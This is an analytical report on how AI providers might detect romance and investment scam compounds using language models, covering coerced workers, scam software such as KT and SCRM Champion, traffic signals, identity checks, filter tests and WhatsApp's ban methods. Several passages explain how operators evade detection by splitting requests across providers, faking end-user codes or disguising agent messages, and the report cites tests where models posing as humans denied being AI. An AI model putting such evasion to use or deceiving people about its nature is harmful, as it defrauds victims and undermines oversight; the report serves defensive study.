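
The person typing may also be a victim. The Star's *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (2026) cites a UN human rights office estimate that around 300,000 workers are caught up in the industry in the region. Meta quotes a US Institute of Peace figure of up to 300,000 people forced into scamming worldwide. The first description is broader, and some workers presumably take the job knowing what it is. But coercion is common enough that a provider should expect to find it. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, describing thousands of scam workers as enslaved and beaten.

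Usage patterns can't distinguish a captive from a willing scammer, or either from a supervisor who uses the same computers, but the text of their conversations sometimes can. Some Poipet conversations referred to apparent detention, escape attempts and the criminal liability of people whom traffickers had forced to work. Even then, OpenAI said it could not determine any individual's circumstances.

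There is still a strong case for banning the accounts, because other people are losing their savings, but a ban may hurt the worker more than the compound. The compound can open another free account, and OpenAI says that large scam centres very often try to restart after a disruption. The worker, however, may miss a quota, and Okindo said that bosses beat workers who fell short and shocked them with electric batons. DVB's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026) describes supervisors carrying such batons between the desks where Koorimannil worked. No published case documents a punishment after a ban, so this risk is inferred from how the compounds operate. It may be a reason to ban all of a network's accounts at once, since a supervisor can more easily blame one worker for losing one account than a roomful of workers for losing all of them.

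Referrals to the police need more care than bans. The name, phone number or address on an account may belong to a captive, while the person who profits may have no account. If a provider sends only a list of account holders, the police may treat everyone on it as a suspect. Records of debts, fines and false job offers would help show who is a captive, but those records are in the conversations, so a provider that had read none of them could send only the list. OpenAI says that it shared indicators from Poipet with industry partners and relevant authorities. It doesn't name them or say whether it also shared the evidence of trafficking.

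A provider could also show the worker the number of an anti-trafficking group such as HAART Kenya, which helped in Okindo's rescue, but supervisors walk between the desks and one of them could see it first.

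## Translation and reply software sold to scammers

Some compounds buy software with built-in AI models, so the AI provider's direct customer is the software vendor rather than the scammers. Koorimannil, who posed as "Ella", used one such program. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1588* (2026) identifies it as KT and the compound as Tai Chang, in Myanmar. KT supported his conversations and monitored his performance. He said his captors beat him for poor results, and he later paid about $5,300 for his release.

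*Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) examines two products, KT and the 007TG suite. Di Girolamo wrote it for C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that studies conflict and security. C4ADS worked with AP and interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines who had used the tools.

### What the software does

KT Smart Translation is a desktop program that lets a worker log in to accounts on any of 14 platforms and chat with targets in more than 100 languages. Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT and the South Korean service Papago supply the translations. The program records the chats, and overseers can have them translated into Chinese at any time. Its menus come in languages such as Burmese, Nepali, Amharic and Oromo, which would suit workers recruited in Southeast Asia, South Asia and the Horn of Africa.

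The worker can also open four chatbots beside a conversation. One runs on Google's Gemini, one searches the web and one takes bug reports. The fourth, for role play, stores facts the worker enters about a profession and suggests replies that someone in that profession might give. A worker posing as an engineer could use it to answer a question he doesn't understand.

007TG sold 13 products. One of them, SCRM Champion, put accounts on 15 platforms into a single dashboard, wrote automatic replies and suggested follow-up messages. A 2024 job advertisement for an engineer to build it described a system that would show a worker whether a colleague had already spoken to a target. Workers could then pass targets to one another. Another product, CloudSeven, took random screenshots of workers' desktops and used AI to write reports on their behaviour.

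An analysis of cryptocurrency payments commissioned by AP found that scammers who bought these tools took in tens of millions of dollars. According to the AI Incident Database's *SCRM Champion* page, wallet records link 007TG alone to at least four scam networks that received at least $75 million. The records don't show how much of that money the software helped bring in.

### How much C4ADS could see

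Di Girolamo downloaded KT and CloudSeven and unpacked their front-end code, which runs on the user's own computer. He could not do this with SCRM Champion because its code was encrypted, but the vendor's public documentation listed the APIs it used, OpenAI's and Dify's. Dify is a platform for building apps on several models. The list does not show which OpenAI model SCRM Champion used, or which other models it reached through Dify.

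CloudSeven's code names about 20 models and model suppliers, including Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. The list shows what the program could call, but not what it did call or whose account was billed. Some programs have each customer enter their own API key. If CloudSeven worked this way, the scam group would have been the provider's customer.

The evidence that KT's role-play bot ran on GPT-4 is weaker. Di Girolamo asked the bot which model it used, and it answered GPT-4. Language models often get this question wrong, and a vendor can program a bot to give a particular answer. OpenAI could settle this from its own records.

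It is also unclear how many of the vendors' customers were scammers. Both vendors presented their products as tools for *chuhai*, the expansion of Chinese businesses into foreign markets, and AP's *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* (2026) acknowledges that the software has legitimate uses. Di Girolamo argues that the developers probably had criminals in mind, because they advertised heavily on Telegram, took cryptocurrency, hid who owned the business and sold features for disguising accounts. An honest exporter might put up with the Telegram advertising and cryptocurrency payments, but has less need to disguise accounts. But he doesn't estimate how many customers were honest, and a provider that bans a vendor bans everyone who uses its software.

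007TG shut down in December 2025, saying hackers had disabled its servers. Similar products were already on sale. Frank on Fraud's *How ChatGPT Helps Scammers Execute Killer Fraud Schemes* (2025), a post by a fraud researcher, describes "Hello GPT", which offers translation and automatic replies on WhatsApp, Telegram, Tinder, Bumble and other apps.

### The traffic beside that of a lawful business

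If 1,000 scam workers use one vendor's software, and each holds 40 conversations a day with ten exchanges in each, translating both sides takes 800,000 requests a day. Nearly all of these requests are a sentence or two long, and they may all arrive under one API key.

A company that sells support software to online shops would produce the same total if 1,000 agents each answered 40 customers. Its requests would also be short, come in many languages and follow shift hours. A travel app that translates messages between guests and hosts would look much the same. The provider can therefore learn little from volume except that the operator has a busy product.

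A target may write every day for weeks, whereas a customer stops writing when the parcel arrives, but this difference isn't visible when the software sends isolated lines for translation. SCRM Champion's reply bot needed the earlier messages to write a sensible answer, so it should have left a clearer trace with OpenAI than KT's translations did, unless the software trimmed the history. Dify can filter data before it leaves the vendor's systems, which lawful companies do to protect their customers' details.

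The languages being translated might be a more useful signal. A support centre usually has staff who work in a few languages and customers who write in many. KT handles many languages on both the workers' and the targets' side, and it translates some of the same chats again, into Chinese, for the overseers. Software could look for texts that an operator translates from, say, Arabic into Amharic and shortly afterwards into Chinese. It would need only the languages and a fingerprint of each text.

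A Chinese phone maker with a support office in Addis Ababa would produce that pattern too, though probably with fewer language combinations. It is not known whether the difference is large enough to be useful. The 007TG advertisement also listed reverse translation as a requirement. The software translates a message and then translates it back as a check. Careful translators do this too, so it is not a sign of fraud.

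Subject matter would separate the two businesses far better than any of these patterns, because support messages are about refunds and passwords, while a scam worker's are about loneliness, dinner and gold prices. A classifier could estimate the share of affectionate messages under each key without showing anyone the messages. The provider could then set aside most of the shops, though a translation service for international couples would score as high as the scammers' software.

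### Work spread over several companies

KT's design splits the conversation with a single target among its suppliers. DeepL may translate the target's question about cattle prices, OpenAI's model may suggest a rancher's answer, and Papago may translate that answer for a Korean reader, so each service receives only an ordinary request about farming. If workers divided the 800,000 daily translations equally among the four services, each would receive 200,000 a day, which is still plausible for a shop's customer support software.

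CloudSeven could switch between models even more freely. Its list includes companies that host other developers' models, so requests to Llama might go through different hosts at different times. Anyone can also download Llama, Qwen and several other models on the list and run them on their own servers, in which case no provider sees the traffic. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that the malicious users it disrupted increasingly seemed to use several companies' models.

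A provider that bans a vendor of this software may only send the vendor's traffic to another model. Di Girolamo points out that the software lets scammers change models easily if they lose access to one. The ban still has some effect if the replacement translates worse or costs more, but many models translate ordinary text well.

The vendor of SCRM Champion is better placed to recognise fraud than any of its suppliers. The software was meant to hold the messages from every platform, each target's history and the names of the workers who had dealt with that target. Anyone with those records could easily recognise a fraud. AI providers can't obtain the records from API traffic, and privacy law limits what they can tell one another about their users. But they can share the name of a product that its vendor advertises publicly, and each can then look for the vendor among its own customers.

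### Labels for end users

Providers can partly solve the problem of many people behind one key by letting the operator attach a code to each request for the person who caused it. In 2025 OpenAI's API had an optional field for this called "safety_identifier", and Anthropic's had one called "user_id". Both companies asked for a code rather than a name or email address. An operator can make one by hashing a username, which scrambles it so that the same username always gives the same code.

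In the example above, labels would split the 800,000 daily requests into 1,000 streams of 800. The provider could then see whether one person was working through the night or had 40 conversations open. It could also cut off one person without closing the vendor's whole account, which matters most when the vendor's customers include both honest exporters and scammers.

All of this depends on what the operator puts in the field. A vendor that wants to protect scammers can leave it empty or fill it with codes that don't correspond to people. An empty field doesn't prove that a vendor is hiding anything, because many honest developers never fill in optional fields. Making the field compulsory would remove that excuse, but vendors could still enter false codes.

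When SCRM Champion replies automatically, even an honest vendor could label either the worker or the target as the end user. Labeling workers would show the provider that each has a suspiciously large number of conversations, while labeling targets would show thousands of people with one conversation each, as with a shop's chatbot. The provider would have to specify that the label belongs to whoever controls the account sending the messages.

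Software can check the labels to some extent. If the same conversation history keeps appearing under different labels, the labels probably don't represent people. But comparing histories requires fingerprints of the text, and shared accounts in a small business could produce the same pattern.

### Starting from the advertisement

The known cases of this kind were discovered through sources other than the AI services' traffic. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users, whose makers marketed it for romance scams. It offered several AI models and advertised Claude as a "high EQ model" (high emotional intelligence). Other models supplied pictures for the scammers' profiles. The bot supported scams against people in the United States, Japan and South Korea, and one user asked it to compliment a potential victim.

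Anthropic learned of the bot from an independent researcher. Anthropic's report links to a Frank on Fraud article about "Super-AI", a Telegram channel with over 131,000 members, so the bot and the channel may belong to the same service. Visitors to the channel could watch scammers ask questions and receive answers. In one exchange, an elderly man had told a scammer that his daughter wanted him to move to California so she could help him, and that he didn't want to get in her way. The suggested reply referred to his "deep fatherly love".

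Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 10,000 users chose Claude, or how many were scammers. Some may have been curious visitors or people who wanted a cheap chatbot. The sellers stated the bot's purpose in public, which matters for detection because anyone could learn it without reading private conversations. The documentation that revealed SCRM Champion's use of OpenAI was also public.

A provider that finds such an advertisement still has to identify the account behind it, which it could do with a test message. An investigator obtains a trial version, as Di Girolamo did with KT, and types a phrase that nobody else would write. Software then searches the provider's traffic for that phrase, and a match identifies the vendor's key. The search has to process other users' text, but it shows the investigator only the test message. The test fails if the product sends the message to another company's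 model, so the investigator may have to repeat it with each of the product's functions. If the provider doesn't store the vendor's traffic, the search has to run as the requests arrive.

AP's investigation gave OpenAI a lead of this sort, and OpenAI banned three accounts based on what AP shared. AP doesn't say whether the accounts belonged to vendors or to individual scam workers. Banning three workers would have changed almost nothing, but banning KT's account could have interrupted work at many compounds until KT found another supplier.

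### Identity checks for API customers

C4ADS makes five proposals, two of which would directly change what a provider knows. One is that AI developers verify customers' identities before giving them API access.

KT claimed to belong to a Singaporean company, KT Technology, which does not appear in Singapore's company register. A provider that checked the register would have had good reason to refuse KT access. KT could still have applied in an individual's name, or bought access from a reseller, as the dating studio did.

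007TG would have been harder to stop. Di Girolamo concludes that it was probably the same business as HiSeven, a registered Singaporean company with a named chief executive and offices in Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. HiSeven had signed a memorandum of understanding with Alibaba Cloud, whose online marketplace listed both SCRM Champion and CloudSeven. HiSeven would probably have passed any ordinary identity check, but the provider also needed to know what the company was selling and to whom.

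The 007TG suite included services for renting phone numbers, issuing virtual payment cards and routing traffic through other internet addresses. Verifying customers by phone and card is therefore a weak check, because the same vendor sold access to both. Passports and company registrations are harder to fake, though a vendor can pay somebody else to apply for the account.

Checks on account details work well once someone has identified the group. In October 2024, Anthropic's automated systems banned two of four accounts created by North Korean hackers before the hackers had sent any prompts, and the hackers abandoned the other two. The hackers were using internet addresses and domains that security researchers had already reported. A new software vendor has no such history. Identity checks would do more to keep banned vendors out than to stop new ones, because a returning vendor would need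 a new person or company to vouch for it each time. The checks would also give the police a name to start from.

Identity checks mainly burden honest developers. A student may lack the right document, a volunteer may not want to send a passport to an AI company, and a two-person business may give up after a week's delay. The following invented figures show how this burden depends on whom the provider checks. Suppose 500,000 honest developers and 200 vendors of scam software apply in a year, and checking all of them stops half the vendors but also loses 2% of the honest developers. The provider would stop 100 vendors and lose 10,000 honest developers, or 100 for each vendor stopped.

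A spending threshold would improve this ratio. If each of the 800,000 translations uses 150 tokens and a million tokens cost $1, the vendor in the earlier example spends $120 a day, or about $3,600 a month. If the provider checks only accounts that spend over $500 a month, and 5% of honest developers spend that much, it checks 25,000 honest developers and loses 500 of them, or five for each vendor stopped. A young company would also face the check only once it had some income and a reason to complete it. The vendor could try to stay below the threshold by splitting its traffic among eight or more accounts, but the provider might be able to link them through shared details.

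In 2025, OpenAI began requiring a government-issued ID from organisations that wanted access to certain advanced models. This does little to prevent romance and investment fraud, because scammers don't need the most capable models to produce short chat messages. An ID requirement aimed at this fraud would have to depend on how much a customer uses the service rather than which model it chooses.

### Counting translations and tracing their origin

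C4ADS also proposes that developers of translation software track the volume and origin of requests to detect activity consistent with scams. Changes in volume are more useful than totals. An account that goes from no requests to 800,000 a day within a week is worth reviewing, although a shop's software might show the same increase before a holiday sale.

A request's origin is informative only if the provider can see it. If KT's desktop program contacts the AI models directly, the requests carry the compound's internet address. If they pass through the vendor's server first, the provider sees only the address of that server, which may be in Singapore or Virginia. Di Girolamo doesn't say which route KT used.

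A provider could look for traffic from scam compounds by comparing its own traffic with a list of internet addresses used there, without reading any text. AP analysed 202,013 connections from devices at four compounds in Myanmar, including Tai Chang, using commercial advertising data that recorded each device's coordinates and internet address. The data cover only devices that share their location, and AP warns that the accompanying risk scores are not proof of fraud. The satellite internet company Starlink supplies the compounds but is also the largest internet provider in Myanmar, so an address used by a scam centre may be reassigned to an unrelated customer, such as a clinic, within a month.

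Detection mistakes would be most likely to affect other people in the region who depend on translation. A Burmese migrant in Thailand might use a translation app all day to talk to an employer, a landlord and a hospital. The messages are short, go in both directions and come from near the border where many of the compounds stand. An aid group that helps people escape from the compounds would produce the same traffic, probably with Chinese, Amharic and Nepali added. A provider that blocked accounts on volume and origin alone could cut off the people trying to get workers out. It would do better to use those two signals to decide which vendors to ask about their product, starting with what they advertise.

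## An experiment in which safety filters missed every scam conversation

Traffic alone reveals little about most of these accounts, so a provider might have software check every message. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on the friendly part of the fraud in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. They reported that three widely used content filters correctly detected none of 250 scam conversations. The researchers also interviewed people from the compounds and compared an AI agent with human partners over a week of texting.

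### Who writes the friendly messages

Between 2022 and 2025 the researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scam workers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on first contact and trust-building. The other 13% handled taking targets' money, management, money laundering and technical systems. The 87% figure comes from this division alone, although the paper's abstract presents it as the share of all scam labour. Once a target trusts the worker, senior staff take over and ask for the money. The evidence for this handover is stronger than for the 87% figure, because 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic hand-offs.

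A provider may therefore see months of affectionate messages but never the request for payment. The "mentors" who collected the money in "Date Bait" also used ChatGPT to write and translate, so a provider can sometimes see the request too. But senior staff may use a different account or a different company's model.

From late 2024 onwards, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said they used ChatGPT daily. Thirty mentioned using VPNs to reach it. A minority described libraries of successful prompts that managers gave to workers. A provider could use software to look for the same unusual instruction in seemingly unrelated accounts. The software would need only a fingerprint of the text, but a prompt that spreads on social media would also appear in thousands of legitimate accounts.

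None of the insiders reported a fully automated scam. They said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for an API. That may be changing. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) estimates from simulated scams that medium-sized open models, which anyone can download and run, could cut costs by more than 90% compared with human labour.

### A week of texting

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could do the trust-building alone. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, without knowing that one was an AI agent. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

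Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the agent's messages, and GPT-4o summarised the chats. Other software split long replies into bursts, added typing errors and delays, and kept the agent offline overnight. This disguise fooled the volunteers, but Anthropic would have received the text before the software altered it.

The agent's memory would have been more of an obstacle for a provider. Each morning the software built a new prompt from the persona, the day's agenda, a summary of each earlier day and the last 20 messages, then added new messages as they came in. A provider that tracks a conversation by watching its requests grow longer would have lost track of this one every morning, when the new prompt replaced the old one.

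The volunteers trusted the AI partner more. Average trust scores were 3.78 out of 5 for the AI and 3.31 for the human, according to *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026), a WIRED article about the study. The p-value was 0.007, which means that if people trusted both partners equally, chance would produce a gap at least this large about seven times in a thousand. The gap was clearest for emotional trust and connection. The differences in perceived reliability and in trust specific to online chat were not statistically significant.

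On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46%) agreed when the AI asked, and about four (18%) agreed when the human asked. The paper calls this difference significant but gives no p-value. An exact paired test on those counts gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many people agreed to both requests, so the difference could be due to chance.

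The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI asked for a review of a productivity app. Two days earlier, it had claimed to be helping a friend improve that app. Many people would review an app as a favour. The researchers told Greenberg that identical requests would have made the volunteers suspicious.

According to the paper, the human partners came from the lead researcher's university and had six hours of training, though Greenberg describes the human partner as an expert in romance scams. Scam workers have months of practice and may face a beating if they fail. The study is good evidence that a model from early 2025 could keep up a false friendship for a week, but weak evidence that it would outperform a professional. It also can't show how many people would have answered a stranger's first message, because the volunteers had agreed to chat. Installing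 a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

Only one volunteer worked out unaided that a partner was an AI, although 20 of the 22 identified which partner it was after the researchers told them one was an AI. Some had asked the agent directly and accepted its excuses. This weakens one of the signals suggested for the dating-app network, the share of users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, because a convincing persona may not prompt the question often.

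### How the filters scored 0.0%

The researchers considered it unethical to send real victims' conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 dialogues. Each covered seven days of first contact and trust-building, with 30 to 50 turns a day. The instructions came from a scammer's playbook and called for flattery, invented trauma, hints of wealth and talk of a shared future. GPT-4.1 checked the results, and three human experts reviewed 40% of them. The researchers also generated 250 dialogues each for tax scams, e-commerce scams and ordinary chats.

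They then ran Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective, three filters that developers can add to their own apps. Each filter checked one turn at a time, and a conversation counted as flagged if the filter flagged any turn in it.

| Type of conversation | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation API | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
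| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

In the romance row, the filters flagged 5, 47 and 4 of the 250 dialogues, not 0.0%. The researchers' *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix* (2026) explains that another language model then judged whether each flag had found something harmful. It rejected every one. In one case, OpenAI's filter had classified an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. The 0.0% is therefore the share of scam dialogues that a filter flagged for a good reason.

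A provider might count a flag raised for the wrong reason as a detection, because all 250 dialogues were scams and any flag would have led a reviewer to a scammer's account. OpenAI's filter flagged romance baiting 47 times as often as ordinary chat, which looks like a usable signal.

Much of that difference may come from length. The romance dialogues had about 280 turns each. A filter that flagged one turn in 1,350 at random would flag about 19% of dialogues that long, but only 1.5% of chats with 20 turns. The filter may also react to teasing and flirting, and so would flag honest couples too. The test didn't include any honest romantic conversations, so it can't show whether the filter distinguishes scams from honest romances.

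### Why friendly talk gets through

OpenAI's filter and Perspective look mainly for abusive or otherwise harmful language. They missed every tax scam too, so their results don't show that romance baiting is especially hard to detect. Llama Guard 3's results are more informative because its categories include non-violent crime. It caught nearly all the tax scams, which use threats and urgency, but almost none of the romance baiting.

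A husband and a scam worker might both write "Have you eaten yet?" If they send it equally often, the message provides no evidence about which of them is writing. A stricter filter would flag more husbands without getting any better at telling them apart from scam workers. The same was true of single exchanges in the dating-app network.

A whole conversation can contain more evidence than its separate messages. Suppose each message is 2% more likely to come from a scammer than from an honest partner, and that each is independent evidence. No filter could do anything useful with one such message, but 280 of them would multiply the odds of fraud by about 250 (1.02 to the power of 280). Real messages are far from independent, because a man who flatters his girlfriend on Monday will probably do it again on Tuesday. The true gain would therefore be much smaller, and there would be none if scammers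 and honest partners wrote alike.

Gressel and colleagues propose that detectors track a conversation over time and look for rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. That seems sensible, but they say the talk of money often starts after the handover. Their experiment doesn't test the proposal, because its dialogues end before money comes up.

The experiment also doesn't test what providers do internally. The three filters are general-purpose tools, and none of them examines an account's whole history, links accounts or uses payment details. The dialogues are synthetic, and GPT-4.1 may write smoother scam messages than a tired worker handling thirty chats, who might call a target by someone else's name.

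### Replies from the AI companies

The researchers told Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about their findings in August 2025. The version of the paper published at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026 has the same headline figures. OpenAI and Google did not answer Greenberg's questions. Anthropic replied that the study used a model it no longer offers, and that it has since introduced new fraud detection systems. It also said that it now tests every model on simulated romance scams before launch, and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately throughout in 97% of them.

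Greenberg's article later calls the 97% a detection rate, but it most likely measures how often Claude avoids helping a scammer, not how many scammers' accounts Anthropic finds. The system card for Claude Opus 5 describes how Anthropic tests long conversations in general. Another Claude model plays a user from a description written by policy experts, and the score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved properly throughout. This interpretation of the 97% assumes that the romance test works the same way.

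Gressel and colleagues objected that the test probably includes the request for money, which is easier to recognise than friendly conversation. The system card also reports that, in several areas, Claude's failures were concentrated in requests presented as mock-ups, fiction or role play. This is another reason for caution, because an operator can easily present a romantic persona as role play.

The researchers also retested whether models admit to being AI. In 2025, they had told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pose as a human, then asked them five questions, 20 times each. The models never admitted to being AI in 300 answers. In 2026, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 admitted it when told that using AI to deceive people was unethical, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still did not. When asked simply whether they were an AI or a bot, ChatGPT admitted it less than half the time and Claude never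 did. Claude's result is hard to reconcile with the rule on such questions in its constitution.

*Cheap Date?*, published in December 2026, found that the safeguards on the large providers' leading models held up against simulated romance scams. This result may differ from Gressel's because an agent running an entire scam must eventually ask for money, whereas Gressel's agent only had to keep up a friendly conversation. Medium-sized open models did not hold up, and reading more text does not help against a group that runs one on its own servers.

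### Detectors that follow the whole conversation

In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can detect that a scam is approaching its final stage. They started with 177,989 reports to the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation, and used language models to reconstruct 11,573 conversations covering 20 kinds of scam, including romance and investment fraud. At each turn, a detector estimated whether the scammer was about to make the final move, such as asking for payment.

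The best detector was BERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on part of the data. Given one turn near the final stage and one from earlier, it would rank them correctly 83.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector that used only the turn number scored 77.6%. Four large models without special training did worse than the turn-number detector, scoring between 63.3% and 69.9%.

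That comparison makes counting turns look more useful than it is for anyone who wants to read less, because every conversation in the data was a scam and most were short. The turn number helps show how far a known scam has progressed, but it wouldn't help a provider decide whether a conversation is a scam.

Sun and colleagues also measured how early the warnings came. They set each detector to raise a false alarm on 10% of the turns that were not close to the final stage. On average, BERT first warned 1.5 turns before that stage, and the large model that warned earliest did so 2.0 turns before it. These turns come from victims' summaries, in which one sentence may cover a month, so they can't be converted into days.

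The 10% is also a false alarm rate within scam conversations. If the same rate applied to honest conversations, a couple who exchanged 280 messages would set off about 28 false alarms. The study doesn't report the rate for honest conversations, which is the figure a provider needs most.

*The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) describes EARS, a system for recognising scams from what customers tell customer-service staff. EARS makes no decision until telling evidence appears. This should reduce false alarms, but in relationship fraud that evidence may not appear until the subject turns to money, months after the first message. The same study linked over 30% of scam incidents to wider campaigns through resources that the scammers had reused. The largest campaign accounted for 3,809 incidents. Comparing incidents can therefore reveal an organisation that would not be visible in any single conversation.

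Better detectors will need more real conversations, and these are hard to collect. Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025), in *Victim as a Service*, built a system in which a language model plays the target and keeps scammers talking over long periods. Eder (2025), in *Honeypot LLM Creation of the Scam Conversation Corpus*, did something similar on Instagram, Telegram and email, then tested simple classifiers on those conversations and a set of non-scam ones. A provider's non-scam set would have to include flirting, long-distance couples and romantic role play. There appears to be no published error rate for such a test.

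The target of a scam could also run the detector. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) presents a chatbot for users of the messaging app Line that identifies which stage of a romance scam a text belongs to. Someone who requests this check has consented to it and knows whether they believe they are talking to a real person.

### Longer conversations or more of them

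Reading more of a conversation helps a provider most when the scammer also uses the same account to extract money. Software could then detect the change from affection to investments or fees. Before that change, a longer conversation mostly contains more affection, which doesn't show whether the other person knows that "Ella" is fictional.

Comparing an account's conversations with one another might reveal more. Gressel's agent followed a daily agenda, pretending to be ill on the fourth day to win sympathy and mentioning the app on the fifth. One person would suspect nothing on hearing that a new friend was ill, but if an operator ran the agent on a hundred people, all of them would hear about an illness on day four. The model would word it differently each time, so matching fingerprints of the text would fail. Software would have to record what each conversation was about, as a derived signal.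 A legitimate companion app with a scripted storyline could produce the same pattern.

If a scam worker holds 40 conversations of the same length as those in the filter test, either approach requires processing 11,200 messages a week, about half of them from the targets.

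## How WhatsApp and dating services find scammers from account behaviour

WhatsApp looks for scammers without being able to read most of their messages, because end-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient see the text. Its practice is the closest existing test of whether a service can find fraud from behaviour alone, though an imperfect one, because people who report an account send WhatsApp some of that account's messages.

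### Registration, sending and complaints

WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019) gives the fullest description of the method. It covers bulk and automated messaging of every kind, including political spam, but doesn't discuss romance fraud. At the time, WhatsApp had 1.5 billion monthly users and banned about two million accounts a month. It still monitors accounts at the same three stages, according to Sakshi Post's *WhatsApp's Big Crackdown! Over 44 Lakh Indian Accounts Banned* (2026), a news article about WhatsApp's monthly report for India.

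The first stage is registration, when WhatsApp sends a code to a phone number and the new user types it in. Anyone who wants a thousand accounts needs a thousand working numbers, and SIM cards are awkward to buy in bulk. WhatsApp also compares the number, network address and mobile carrier with those of accounts it has already banned. About 20% of bans in 2019 happened at registration, before the account had sent a message. Phone companies' records can help too. In November 2026, Dunya News' *Meta shuts down 176,000 WhatsApp accounts on PTA's request* (2026) reported a mass closure in Pakistan of accounts that used deactivated or recycled numbers.

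Next, WhatsApp measures how an account sends messages. If someone registers and five minutes later tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds, software bans the account at once. A new account that writes to dozens of people who don't have its number in their contacts is harder to judge, since it may belong to a spammer or to someone announcing a new phone number, so the software looks again at how suspicious the registration was. It also checks for the "typing" notice that appears while a person writes, because a crude program may send messages without triggering it.

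A careful scam worker could stay below these limits. Koorimannil's roughly 1,700 targets a day would be easy to notice if they were all contacted from one account. If he had spread them over 50 profiles, he would have written by hand to about 34 strangers a day from each.

Message recipients are the third source of evidence. When a stranger writes for the first time, WhatsApp offers the recipient buttons to block or report the sender. Blocking discloses no text, but reporting discloses messages, though WhatsApp doesn't specify how many. Software sorts the reports by the sender's apparent motive, such as selling something or spreading false information. It also checks who is complaining, because a group could coordinate false reports against someone. A complaint about a stranger's first message counts for more than one about someone the complainer contacted first.

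Complaints are probably much better at catching scammers at first contact than during trust-building. Someone who gets an odd message about golf may report it in seconds, but someone who thinks he has met his future wife has no reason to. Reply rates, which the paper doesn't mention, would also be most useful at the start, when most strangers ignore the message. WhatsApp could presumably measure them without decrypting anything.

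WhatsApp combines these signals with machine learning. Engineers train a model on the records of banned and ordinary accounts, and it learns which early behaviour tends to precede a ban. If earlier systems caught a certain kind of spammer after 50 messages, the model may catch similar spammers after a few. But because it learns from WhatsApp's past decisions, a scam that nobody noticed enters the training data as normal behaviour, and a mistaken ban enters it as abuse unless someone corrects the record.

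It is hard to establish how much of this works without user complaints. In 2019, more than 75% of the accounts that WhatsApp banned for bulk or automated behaviour had no recent user report against them. Of the 4,429,500 accounts it banned in India in October 2026, only 24% were banned before any user had reported them. The Indian share was similar in June 2025, at about 20%, based on numbers in Lokmat Times (2025). The 2019 and Indian shares aren't directly comparable, because the first covers one kind of abuse worldwide and the second covers all bans in one country. A report that came before a ban also may not have caused it. Still, the Indian figures give any service that hopes to manage without complaints reason to be cautious.

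### Large removal counts, no error rate

The latest total for scam-centre bans on WhatsApp alone is 6.8 million, for the first half of 2025. For Facebook and Instagram, Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) reports 10.9 million accounts associated with scam centres in 2025.

Joint operations with the police have since removed millions of accounts. In June 2026, companies working with the FBI deleted over 1.4 million accounts (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta, Starlink and Microsoft team up with the FBI*). An October operation against West African networks removed more than 3.7 million social media accounts (Prokerala, 2026, *US-led scam crackdown removes 3.7 million social media accounts*). With help from the Singapore Police Force, Meta acted on nearly 3.8 million "entities, pages and accounts" on Facebook and Instagram that year (Singapore Police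 Force, 2026).

The Singapore total shows how little such counts reveal about active scammers. Sun (2026) reports in *3.6m ‘shell pages’ on Facebook, Instagram found primed for scams* that 3.64 million of the items were dormant pages, which Meta dealt with in July alone. The pages had no content, but scammers could have bought them for later use, according to La Télé's *Singapour : Meta supprime 3,7 millions de comptes liés à des arnaques* (2026). Removing them may well have been worthwhile, but it didn't interrupt 3.64 million scams.

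Early removal causes a similar difficulty on WhatsApp. Meta says it took down scam-centre accounts before the centres could use them. That is the best time to remove them because nobody has lost money yet, but it also means no victim can confirm that an account was fraudulent. An outsider therefore can't tell an excellent detector from one that bans many harmless new accounts.

The Indian reports are the closest thing to public evidence about mistaken bans. In October 2026, WhatsApp received 15,328 appeals against bans through its complaints process. It acted on 571 complaints of all kinds, which included banning accounts as well as restoring them. So at most 571 of the appeals (3.7%) succeeded. The same calculation for June 2025 gives a maximum of 6.2%.

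Neither percentage measures how many bans were mistakes, because scammers can appeal too, and honest people may give up, not find the complaints process or buy another SIM card. If 1% of October's bans had been mistakes, about 44,000 people would have wrongly lost their accounts, nearly three times the number who appealed.

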